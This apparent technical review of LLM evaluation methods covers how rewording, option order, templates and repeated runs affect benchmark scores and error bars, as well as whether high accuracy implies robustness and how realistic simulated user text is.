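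They also split the average into two factors, repeatability and effective breadth. Repeatability is the chance that a model that has just answered a question correctly will do so again when the question is reworded. It equals Reliable@2 divided by the average. Effective breadth is the average divided by repeatability, and is roughly the share of questions over which the successes are spread. Model A has a repeatability of 100% and a breadth of 60%, while model B has a repeatability of 60% and a breadth of 100%.

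### Rewording compared with running the same text again

Results could differ between wordings just because each wording is a new run. To check, Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness significantly more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

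The direction of this difference follows from the mathematics, so only its size is news. If $p_v$ is the success rate of wording $v$ at the chosen temperature, then for wordings drawn at random

$$\Pr[\text{different wordings disagree}] - \Pr[\text{same wording disagrees}] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_v),$$

which can't be negative. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the gap of 10.6 points implies a variance of 0.053, or a standard deviation of 23 points among the success rates of one question's wordings. Some of that may come from rewordings that changed the question, though people agreed with the automatic checks on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs they reviewed.

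Resampling one prompt therefore overstates how reliable a model is for people who rephrase. If a model always answers a question correctly in half of its wordings and never in the other half, a tester who picks one wording and runs it five times has a 50% chance of seeing five successes, while five customers who each use their own wording have a 3% chance of all getting a right answer. In the experiment, running five wordings once each instead of one wording five times lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points and raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points. Resampling is still the right test for software that sends the same text every time.

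### Which errors shrink with more questions?

A benchmark score can be off for several reasons. The benchmark may happen to contain easy questions, the template may suit the model, some questions may have an unlucky wording, and the model may be lucky on a particular run. With $n$ questions, $t$ templates, $w$ wordings of each question and $r$ runs of each text, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{nw} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nwtr}.$$

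Interactions add further terms. For instance, a template that suits some questions better than others contributes a variance divided by $nt$.

Every term except the template term has $n$ in the denominator. Suppose a model's score varies across templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, and all other sources of variation combined have a standard deviation of 40 points on a single question. The table gives the standard error of the score, in points.

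| Questions | One template | Nine templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

With one template, the error never falls below 3 points, however many questions the tester adds. With nine, the choice of templates contributes only $3/\sqrt{9}$, or 1 point. Using nine templates needn't take any extra model runs, because the tester can use each one for a ninth of the questions.

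Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, offers a systematic way to measure these components and plan around them. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes its two stages. In the first, the generalizability study, the tester runs a small experiment that combines, say, every question with every template, and estimates how much variance each source contributes. In the second, the decision study, the tester puts these estimates into an error formula like the one above to compare possible designs before running the full test.

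The small experiment has to repeat some runs. If a model fails a question once under one template, the template may suit that question badly or sampling may have produced a wrong answer by chance, and one result isn't enough to tell which.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the theory to 200 MMLU questions with four templates and three models. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the template terms together made up 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the templates. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Messing excluded it, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the variance to 70%. Because one badly formatted template can account for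 most of the estimated variance, a tester should check the scoring before estimating variances.

The 2.7% also applies only to a test of that size. Using all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would shrink the question terms by a factor of 70, to less than the templates' current share, but it would not reduce any shift that a template causes across all questions.

An error bar that leaves out such shifts becomes more misleading as the data grow. Messing showed this by having language models score responses from Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot responses. With one judge model and one judging prompt, the 95% confidence intervals were about right for 100 comparisons. For 2,000, they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of a single setup.

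Error bars based only on repeated runs are even narrower. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, bases its intervals on reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing's intervals also include variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, and they separate none of these pairs.

### What to average over

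Averaging makes sense only for interchangeable variations. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule for testers to apply before seeing the data. If the name of the reported result specifies a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of worked examples in the prompt, testers should report each value of that setting separately. If it doesn't, and the setting's values are interchangeable, testers should average over them. Under this rule, testers would usually average over wording and option order, and they would report a temperature chosen by the developer.

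Li and Ni tested models on four benchmarks with every combination of four instruction wordings and four option orders, first without worked examples and then with two. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with them. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. They found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, most of them involving the same Llama model. Llama's drop on ARC came from the format of the examples, and disappeared when they presented the examples as earlier turns of a chat.

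Models being compared should also be tested on the same variations. Li and Ni compared a model with itself, testing each copy on half of the 16 combinations. When the settings were pooled, one copy came out as the winner 18.7% of the time.

Judging individual questions takes more variations than judging a model. If someone wants to know which questions a model finds hard, the relevant figure is the share of the differences between questions that would appear again under another wording and option order. Li and Ni call this reliability and found that it was at most 0.65 for a single combination. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $K$ combinations,

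$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1},$$

where $\rho_1$ is the figure for one. Starting from 0.65, five combinations give 0.90. Starting from 0.30, it takes about 20 to reach the same level.

### How many templates does an average need?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a procedure for choosing the number of variations when each one changes the prompts for the whole benchmark:

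1. Choose a margin of error and how often the result may miss it. They suggest 1 point and 10% of the time.
2. Define the set of allowed variations. For multiple-choice questions, they varied the instruction's wording, the option order, the option labels and the characters between options.
3. Run a reference model under a large number of variations, such as 100, and treat the average as the true score.
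4. Draw many subsets of each size from those 100 and record how far each subset's average is from the true score. The required number is the smallest size for which the 95th percentile of these distances is within the margin.
5. Run every model under that many randomly chosen variations, and report the spread of its scores along with the average.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, with Llama as the reference. The variance of a model's scores across variations ranged from nearly zero to 0.0051, which is a standard deviation of about 7 points. The table shows roughly how many variations are needed at different levels of variance, if the scores follow a bell curve.

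| Variance of scores | Standard deviation | Variations needed | Likely result of the procedure with 100 variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 points | 4 | 4 |
| 0.0003 | 1.7 | 12 | 11 |
| 0.0010 | 3.2 | 39 | 28 |
| 0.0051 | 7.1 | 196 | 67 |

The last two columns differ because the procedure draws its subsets from the same 100 variations that define the true score. A subset containing all 100 has no error by construction, so the procedure can never return a number above 100. It works well when the result is small, but a result above about 30 means the tester should start with more variations.

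Lior and colleagues also require the estimated variance to be within 0.01 of the true one. This requirement has no effect, because the largest variance they found was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy it.

The measured variance can also come partly from differences in the questions used to test each variation. In the SimpleQA tests, Lior and colleagues drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 for every variation. Changing the questions would by itself produce a variance of nearly 0.0002. Four of the five models had variances between 0.0001 and 0.0003, so their results are weak evidence that the prompts mattered at all. Using the same questions for every variation would avoid this problem.

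The reference runs are the main expense. Llama-3.3-70B cost $420 to test, and the other four models cost $60 to $100 each. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variations as the 70B model, so a tester may be able to find a safe number of variations using a cheaper model. Someone who can't afford that many can run fewer and accept a wider margin of error.

### Estimating a whole distribution from a few results

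An average over templates doesn't show how badly a poor template does. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* suggests the 5th percentile for that purpose, but measuring it directly means running every template on every question. The paper's method, PromptEval, fills in most of the grid by prediction:

1. Choose which combinations of template and question to run. At each step, take the template with the fewest results so far, then choose a question that it hasn't met, again preferring those with the fewest results.
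2. Fit a model in which template $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the chance of a right answer is
$$\Pr[Y_{ij}=1] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$
3. Estimate each template's score by averaging its real results with the predicted chances for the questions it hasn't met.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the percentiles.

For example, a model has answered two of four questions using a template of strength 1, one of them correctly. The other two questions have difficulties of 0.15 and 1.4, so the predicted chances of a correct answer are 70% and 40%. The template's estimated score is $(1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.4)/4$, or 52.5%.

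The simple model can share information in this way because it assumes that a good template is good for every question. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* reports accurate percentiles for 100 templates using only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. In most of the experiments, 200 results were enough to estimate the median, but the extreme percentiles needed more.

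The method suits a developer choosing a template. It is less suitable for estimating the accessibility of individual questions, because the simple model cannot represent a wording that helps on one question and hurts on another.

The same paper ran 15 open models under 100 templates on all of MMLU. Overall scores varied little, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. If 100 scores roughly follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest are about five standard deviations apart, so a typical template was probably only about 2 points from the average.

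### Other ways to summarise sensitivity

Researchers have proposed several single numbers for how much a model depends on its prompt.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Performance spread | Score under the best template minus score under the worst |
| Performance drop rate | Fall in score after a perturbation, divided by the original score |
| PromptSensiScore | Chance that two prompts for the same question give different results, averaged over questions |
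| POSIX | Average change in the log-probability of a response when the prompt is reworded |

Performance spread grows with the number of templates. If the templates' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 6 points with ten templates and 10 points with 100. The drop rate depends on the starting score, since an 8-point fall is a 10% drop from 80 and a 20% drop from 40.

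Both use totals for the whole benchmark, so they miss changes that cancel out. If one template gets only the first of two questions right and another gets only the second right, both score 50% and the spread is zero. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with PromptSensiScore, which compares results question by question and gives this example the maximum score of 1. When answers are marked right or wrong and prompts are drawn at random, the score equals Access@2 minus Reliable@2. Model A from the start of the section would score 0 and model B 0.48. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a score below 0.1 as robust.

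However, a model that fails every question under every prompt would also score 0. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the variance of a question's results across templates, which is zero when the model fails the question under all of them. Testers should therefore always report such measures together with accuracy.

POSIX doesn't use correctness at all. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take $N$ prompts $x_i$ with the same intent and the model's response $y_i$ to each, and compute

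$$\psi = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\; \frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j},$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$. The index can therefore show that a model's confidence has changed even when its answer hasn't, and it also works for open-ended requests. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, it was 1.12 across templates and 0.16 across paraphrases. In other words, changing the template typically made a response about three times more or less probable per token, while a paraphrase changed the probability by a factor of about 1.2. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had slightly more effect than templates.

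The high POSIX figure for templates may partly reflect differences in answer format, which also mislead likelihood scoring. For example, a template that asks for "(B)" instead of "B" changes the probability of the response without changing the model's choice. POSIX also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

### A worked design with 4,800 calls

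A developer wants to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions and how much its answers depend on wording, option order and chance. The template and temperature are fixed, and the budget allows 4,800 calls to the model. Suppose the model's accuracy is 80%, so the variance of a single result is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Suppose also that 0.10 of this variance comes from the question, 0.02 from the wording, 0.01 from the option order and 0.03 from the run. The table compares five ways to spend the budget.

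| Questions | Wordings | Orders | Runs | Standard error of accuracy | Sources it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 points | None |
| 1,200 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | All, if wording and order act independently |
| 600 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | All |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | Runs only |
| 200 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 | All |

If accuracy is the only goal, it is best to ask as many different questions as possible, once each, in a random wording and order. Each new question reduces all four parts of the error, while repeating a question does not reduce the largest part. In Messing's MMLU experiment, running each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the design chosen with generalizability theory, which used all 200 available questions before adding templates.

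*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for choosing the number of runs. The tester runs 100 questions ten times each, then increases $K$, the planned number of runs, until the average variance within a question divided by $K$ is small compared with the variance between questions. In one example, the variance within a question is 0.03 and the variance between questions is 0.13, so three runs would reduce the first figure to 0.01. The rule shows when more runs would barely improve the precision of the total score, but not whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

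The developer also wants to know why answers change, so the third design, with 600 questions, is a reasonable compromise. It works like this:

1. Draw 600 questions at random and leave out any whose options can't be shuffled.
2. Draw two wordings for each question from a checked set. Treat the original as one of the candidates, since models may have memorised it.
3. Choose two option orders for each question, so that the correct answers fall equally often in each position across the test.
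4. Combine both wordings with both orders, which gives four texts per question, and run each text twice in a new conversation.
5. Give every model in the comparison the same 2,400 texts.

The accuracy is the average of the 4,800 results. Its standard error has to be calculated from the 600 question averages, because results on the same question aren't independent. Treating all 4,800 as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 1.4.

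To separate the sources, the developer compares pairs of answers to the same question.

| What differs between the two answers | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|
| Only the run | 6% |
| The run and the option order | 8% |
| The run and the wording | 10% |
| All three | 12% |

The variance from each source is half of its increase over the top row, which gives 0.01 for order and 0.02 for wording. If wording and order act independently, the increases add up and the bottom row is 12%. A clearly lower figure would mean that the effect of a wording depends on the option order. With 600 questions, these percentages have standard errors of up to about 1 point, so the test would probably detect the effect of wording but could miss the effect of order.

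The bottom row also gives the success rates for two people who use different wordings and see the options in different orders. The probability that both get a right answer is $0.80 - 0.12/2$, or 74%, and the probability that at least one does is 86%.

Fewer queries can still provide some of this. Faghih and colleagues simulated asking half of a benchmark's questions in two wordings each, which takes as many queries as one ordinary run. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this put the average, Access@2 and Reliable@2 within 5 points of their full values at least 95% of the time, for every model. With three wordings for a third of the questions, Reliable@3 met that standard on BFCL for only 6% of the models. A margin of 5 points is also too wide to separate models that are nearly tied.

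Reliable@5 needs at least five wordings per question. The developer could spend the 4,800 calls on 480 questions in ten wordings each, with a random option order every time. This would measure the model's reliability across the benchmark fairly well, but not its reliability on any one question. Even if the model succeeds on all ten wordings of a question, the accessibility of that question could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

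## Does a model that masters a task become robust on it?

Testing a model with several wordings, option orders and repeated runs takes many times as much computation as an ordinary benchmark. The extra work would be unnecessary if a high enough score on a task implied robustness on it. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue roughly this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, so measuring it separately may deserve less emphasis, and that developers can take very high performance as a sign that a model is ready for use.

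They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA. Each model answered every question once in each of 24 configurations, which combined:

- two wordings of the template
- two or four worked examples
- three levels of noise (none, another character in place of each space, or random strings around the prompt)
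- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6

A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers were the same. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 more points of consistency. On IMDB, accuracy ranged from 95% to 97% and consistency from 81% to 94%.

The experiment covers only some of the variation that users produce. It varied the wording of the template, but not the wording of the questions or the order of the answer options.

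### Why the correlation looks so strong

Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between easy and hard tests. It is good evidence that models are less consistent on hard tests, but weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models will be more consistent on the same test.

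Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that the consistency is more than a by-product of high accuracy, because it far exceeds a random baseline. For a model with 97% accuracy, the baseline is $0.97^{24}$, or 48%. This assumes that the model has a 97% chance of success on every question, as if all the questions were equally hard. Let $p_q$ be the chance of a right answer to question $q$ in each configuration. If the results are independent, the share of questions with 24 right answers is

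$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[p_q^{24}\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}_q[p_q]\right)^{24}.$$

The right side is the baseline, and the two sides are equal only if $p_q$ is the same for every question. Here are three invented models with 97% accuracy on 100 questions.

| How the model reaches 97% | Right in all 24 configurations |
|---|---|
| 97% chance on every question | 48% |
| Always right on 90 questions, 70% chance on the other 10 | 90% |
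| Always right on 97 questions, always wrong on 3 | 97% |

The last two beat the baseline by more than 40 points only because some questions are harder for them than others. Faghih and colleagues derive a similar result for two wordings. If $\mu$ is a model's average accessibility, its repeatability (the chance that a right answer stays right in a new wording) is $\mu + \mathrm{Var}(A_q)/\mu$. Any spread in difficulty raises repeatability above $\mu$.

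Repeating one configuration 24 times would give a better baseline, because it would keep the differences between questions and leave out the perturbations. The experiment ran each configuration only once, so that comparison isn't available.

Extremely high accuracy guarantees consistency on most questions. If each question is asked in 24 configurations and 1% of all answers are wrong, the errors can affect at most 24% of the questions, so the model must be right in all 24 configurations on at least 76%. At 97% accuracy, the guaranteed share is only 28%, and below about 96% there is no guarantee. Complete mastery therefore brings robustness, but the scores people usually call mastery are too low to ensure it.

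A model can also be consistent because it fails repeatedly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues support their argument with results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies, so a model that always scores zero looks perfectly robust. On FinQA, the benchmark's set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of 14 models, 0.63, but scored only 0.04 out of 1. Excluding it raises the correlation between performance and robustness from −0.11 to 0.61.

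In an appendix, they separate repeated successes from repeated failures and find much the same pattern when they count only the successes. Leaving out the failures removes the problem but ties the measure to accuracy in another way, because a model can't be right in every configuration more often than it is right on average.

### Equally accurate models can differ in reliability

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report an exception to their rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but consistency was 78% for the 120b model and 56% for the 20b model. With 100 questions, a 22-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

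Requiring 24 identical answers magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a question except for random slips. If it slips in 1% of its answers, 79% of the questions will stay consistent, and if it slips in 2.4%, only 56% will. A difference in accuracy of little more than one percentage point could therefore produce the whole gap on BoolQ if the weaker model's extra errors are scattered across many questions, but accuracy doesn't show whether they are.

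Accuracy is a reasonable guide to which of two models is more robust when their accuracies are far apart. Faghih and colleagues ranked models by accuracy on the original wording and by reliable share, the share of questions a model answered correctly in every wording. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's $\tau$ between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the benchmark. But among 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other in accuracy, 143 differed more in reliable share than in accuracy. In 40 pairs the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share, and in 16 of those the difference was statistically significant.

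In the earlier study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 8B with long reasoning answered every original MATH-500 question in their test correctly, and it was right in every wording on 94.2% of the questions. Rewordings that changed the question could account for the remaining 6%, so this result is compatible with the claim that mastery brings robustness. On GSM8K, the same model scored 95.9% on the original wording but was right in every wording on only 72.8% of the questions. Faulty rewordings may explain much of that gap too, but the example shows that a score in the mid-90s is a poor guide to the reliable share.

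Evidence from agents is less favourable to the claim. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. Prompt robustness was accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

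Robustness varied considerably between models, and the latest models generally improved only modestly. Many models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made a fifth of tool calls or other operations fail, but did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Robustness had no systematic relationship with GAIA's three levels of task difficulty.

Part of the disagreement with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues comes from the definitions. A ratio of two averages doesn't favour easy tasks the way strict consistency does, and it misses changes that cancel out. The τ-bench results are also imprecise, since 26 tasks are too few to detect small differences.

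### What scaling, thinking and prompt optimisation change

If robustness depended only on performance, a change that improved a model's score would also improve its reliability by a predictable amount. Faghih and colleagues examined 119 such changes, each on one benchmark. In 48 cases the change was a move to a larger model in the same family, and in 30 it was a switch to Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Another 21 changes added an instruction to reason step by step, and the remaining 20 used GEPA or MIPROv2, programs that search for a better prompt. The table gives average results before and after the change, in percent.

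| Change | Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GSM8K | 88.0 → 94.6 | 67.7 → 81.0 | 95.7 → 97.8 |
| Larger model | MMLU | 67.2 → 75.3 | 47.0 → 56.1 | 85.8 → 90.4 |
| Thinking mode | MATH-500 | 84.4 → 93.7 | 65.7 → 77.2 | 92.9 → 97.6 |
| Thinking mode | MMLU | 70.1 → 67.1 | 51.6 → 40.6 | 86.3 → 89.5 |
| Step-by-step instruction | TruthfulQA | 44.4 → 45.1 | 27.0 → 27.9 | 60.1 → 60.2 |
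| Optimised prompt | TruthfulQA | 49.0 → 56.7 | 19.2 → 28.3 | 74.7 → 79.2 |
| Optimised prompt | GSM8K | 92.2 → 89.6 | 60.0 → 57.0 | 97.2 → 97.0 |

Results from scaling mostly support the idea that models become more robust as they perform better. On GSM8K, the share of questions answered reliably rose by more than accuracy in all ten moves to a larger model. On average, a move made 24% of questions more accessible but 5% less accessible. Some of these changes are due to chance, because rerunning the same model under greedy decoding changed the measured accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of GSM8K questions.

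Thinking mode had the opposite effect on MMLU. Averaged over six sizes of Qwen3, accuracy fell by 3.0 points and the reliable share by 10.9, although the models answered more questions correctly in at least one wording. Qwen3-8B lost 4.4 points of reliable share even though its accuracy rose by 6.2 points, and Qwen3-32B lost 23.2 points of reliable share and 7.1 points of accuracy.

A small rate of random failure could produce this average pattern. MMLU questions typically had seven wordings. If thinking mode made an extra 3.4% of responses fail at random, about a fifth of the questions that the model used to answer correctly in every wording would have at least one failure. That would lower the reliable share from 51.6% to about 40.5%, but accuracy by only 2.4 points. The failures could be responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer. That would be a fault in the set-up rather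 than in the model's reasoning, but anyone who deployed the model with the same settings would still get those failures.

The step-by-step instruction hardly changed any of the totals on TruthfulQA, but it made 21% of the questions more accessible and 20% less accessible. Optimised prompts helped on TruthfulQA but hurt on GSM8K, where the worst case, GEPA's prompt for Gemma-3 4B, made 35% of the questions less accessible.

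These results are a good reason to keep measuring robustness separately, at least when choosing between models with similar scores or changing how a model runs. A developer who switched Qwen3-8B to thinking mode because it scored higher on MMLU would have got a model that less often answered a question correctly in all its wordings.

### Noise or a systematic shift?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also conclude that perturbations act as arbitrary noise, because the type of perturbation made little difference to accuracy. Temperature had no significant effect on average accuracy in any of the six datasets and explained less than 0.01% of the variance. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two template wordings either. Added noise had the largest effect, explaining 0.5% of the variance on RewardBench, a test of judging which response is better.

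The 0.5% figure makes the effect look smaller than it is. Most of the variance in right-or-wrong results comes from differences between questions, and 0.5% of the total variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between the average scores under different kinds of noise. The analysis also compares only averages, so it can't detect changes that cancel out, with some answers going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

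Zhou and colleagues looked inside the models and found that perturbations can push them in a consistent direction. Let $M(x)$ be one internal output of the model for prompt $x$, such as its score for a possible answer, and let $\delta$ be a random perturbation. The *perturbation-induced bias* is the average shift,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[M(x+\delta)] - M(x).$$

Even if the perturbations average to zero, the resulting shift in output may not, because neural networks are nonlinear. Some units, for example, pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Such a unit outputs 0 for an input of 0. If perturbations change that input to 1 or −1 equally often, the output is 1 or 0, which averages 0.5.

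A shift like this can reverse an answer. Suppose a model's score for the correct answer, "nitrogen", is 0.5 higher than its score for "oxygen", and perturbations lower that lead by 0.8 on average, with little variation. The model will then answer "oxygen" to nearly every perturbed prompt. A majority vote over many of them will also be wrong, because voting averages out random noise but not a consistent shift. Adding 0.8 back to the lead would correct most of the answers.

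Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\phi$, an output stays within

$$C + \sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\phi}}$$

of its unperturbed value for all $m$ prompts in a set. Here $C$ is an upper limit on the average shift for any prompt, and $V$ is an upper limit on the variance. Making the model less sensitive to random variation reduces $V$, but the guarantee can never be tighter than $C$. Their correction therefore targets $C$. It uses a linear regression to predict the shift from the model's internal features, then subtracts the prediction from the scores. Fitting the regression takes pairs of clean and perturbed prompts but no answer key. The correction adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, though it requires access to the model's weights.

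They tested it on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The nine tasks included choosing the right ending for a story and answering science questions. The table separates changes to formatting, such as numbering and punctuation, from changes to the text, such as typos. It gives averages over tasks, in points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible answers).

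| Model and perturbation | Lost through perturbation | Regained by the correction | Lost on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formatting | 22.9 | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| Olmo, formatting | 15.4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, formatting | 17.0 | 16.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama, text | 17.7 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| Olmo, text | 23.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen, text | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A model can master a task without becoming robust on it. Olmo scored about 100% on a task that gives two facts and a multiple-choice question, but only about 55% when the formatting changed. The correction raised the score on the reformatted prompts to about 96% without lowering it on the original ones.

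The size of these losses doesn't show how common such failures are, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which a model scored at least 70% and lost more than 1 point under perturbation. Scoring may also exaggerate the effect of formatting. Some formats rename the options, such as from "Option 1" to "Option i)". If the test didn't credit the new labels, a correction that shifted the model's scores back to the old labels would look like recovered ability. This problem is less likely to explain the losses from text changes, which mostly don't change the labels.

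The correction is worthwhile only if perturbed prompts are common enough. For formatting changes, it regained much more performance on perturbed prompts than it lost on clean ones. For text changes, Llama and Olmo lost about as much on clean prompts as they regained on perturbed ones, so a developer would benefit only if at least half of the prompts contained such changes. An adjustable penalty in the regression can protect performance on clean prompts, but it usually lowers performance on perturbed ones.

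In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues applied a similar correction to intermediate layers while Qwen wrote its own answers. Text changes had lowered its GSM8K score by 34.3 points. Correcting layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss, but correcting layer 32 lowered the score further.

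## Do generated variations resemble what people actually write?

Faghih and colleagues give all their checked rewordings of a question equal weight because nobody knows how often people use each one. They suggest weighting them by observed frequency as an extension.

The weights given to different styles of question can change the result, and even which model scores higher. Here are two invented models, tested on equal numbers of formal questions, casual questions and terse fragments such as "main gas in air".

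| Style | Share of users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 10% | 95% | 88% |
| Casual | 30% | 90% | 86% |
| Terse fragment | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Average with equal weights | | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Average weighted by use | | 78.5% | 82.6% |

The last row comes from

$$\hat{A} = \sum_s w_s\,\hat{a}_s,$$

where $w_s$ is the share of users' requests in style $s$ and $\hat{a}_s$ is the model's accuracy on the tested wordings in that style.

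The formula requires at least some results for every style. If a fifth of users write in a style that the tester never generated, such as a dialect, no choice of weights can supply the missing $\hat{a}_s$. Suppose model A scores 78.5% on the other four fifths. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 62.8%, if it always fails on the missing style, to 82.8%, if it never does.

### Longer, politer and cleaner

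Faghih and colleagues varied the structure and tone of their rewordings but told the model to keep each one "natural and fluent", and they never cued it to include misspellings or broken grammar.

Most measurements of the gap between model-written and human text come from simulated users, language models that play the person's side of a conversation. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They summarised the task in each conversation and had several models pursue the same tasks with a chatbot. The table describes the user-side messages.

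| Writer | Words per conversation | Error rate from a grammar checker | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 2.0 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 2.1 | 112 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.9 | 153 |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 21 |

GPT-5.2 comes close to people's error rate but writes more than four times as many words, so matching people on one feature doesn't make the text realistic. UserLM, a model trained on WildChat to write users' messages, produces messages that are shorter and much less varied than people's.

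In other comparisons, simulated users were more polite than people, but the results for message length were mixed. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human participants' turns, but a similar number of words per turn. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes real customers as more direct and often confrontational when a service fails. *TRACER* (2026) lists typos, fillers and unfinished utterances as common in real dialogue but often absent from simulated users' messages.

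Figures from simulated conversations don't apply directly to paraphrases, because a paraphrase stays closer to its source. But the source is usually an edited benchmark question, and models seem to write in a formal, complete style unless told otherwise. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B write a request for each of 100 everyday goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, without telling it to sound like a user. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model judge gave the requests an average of 1.02 for informality and 1.66 for brevity.

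Asking a model for a different style only partly works. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026), a model paraphrased prompts with instructions to lower or raise particular linguistic measures. It lowered 46.2% of the measures when told to lower them and raised 61.5% when told to raise them. Only 30.8% moved correctly in both directions. A tester who asks for terse or casual wordings should therefore measure the style of the results before assigning them a weight.

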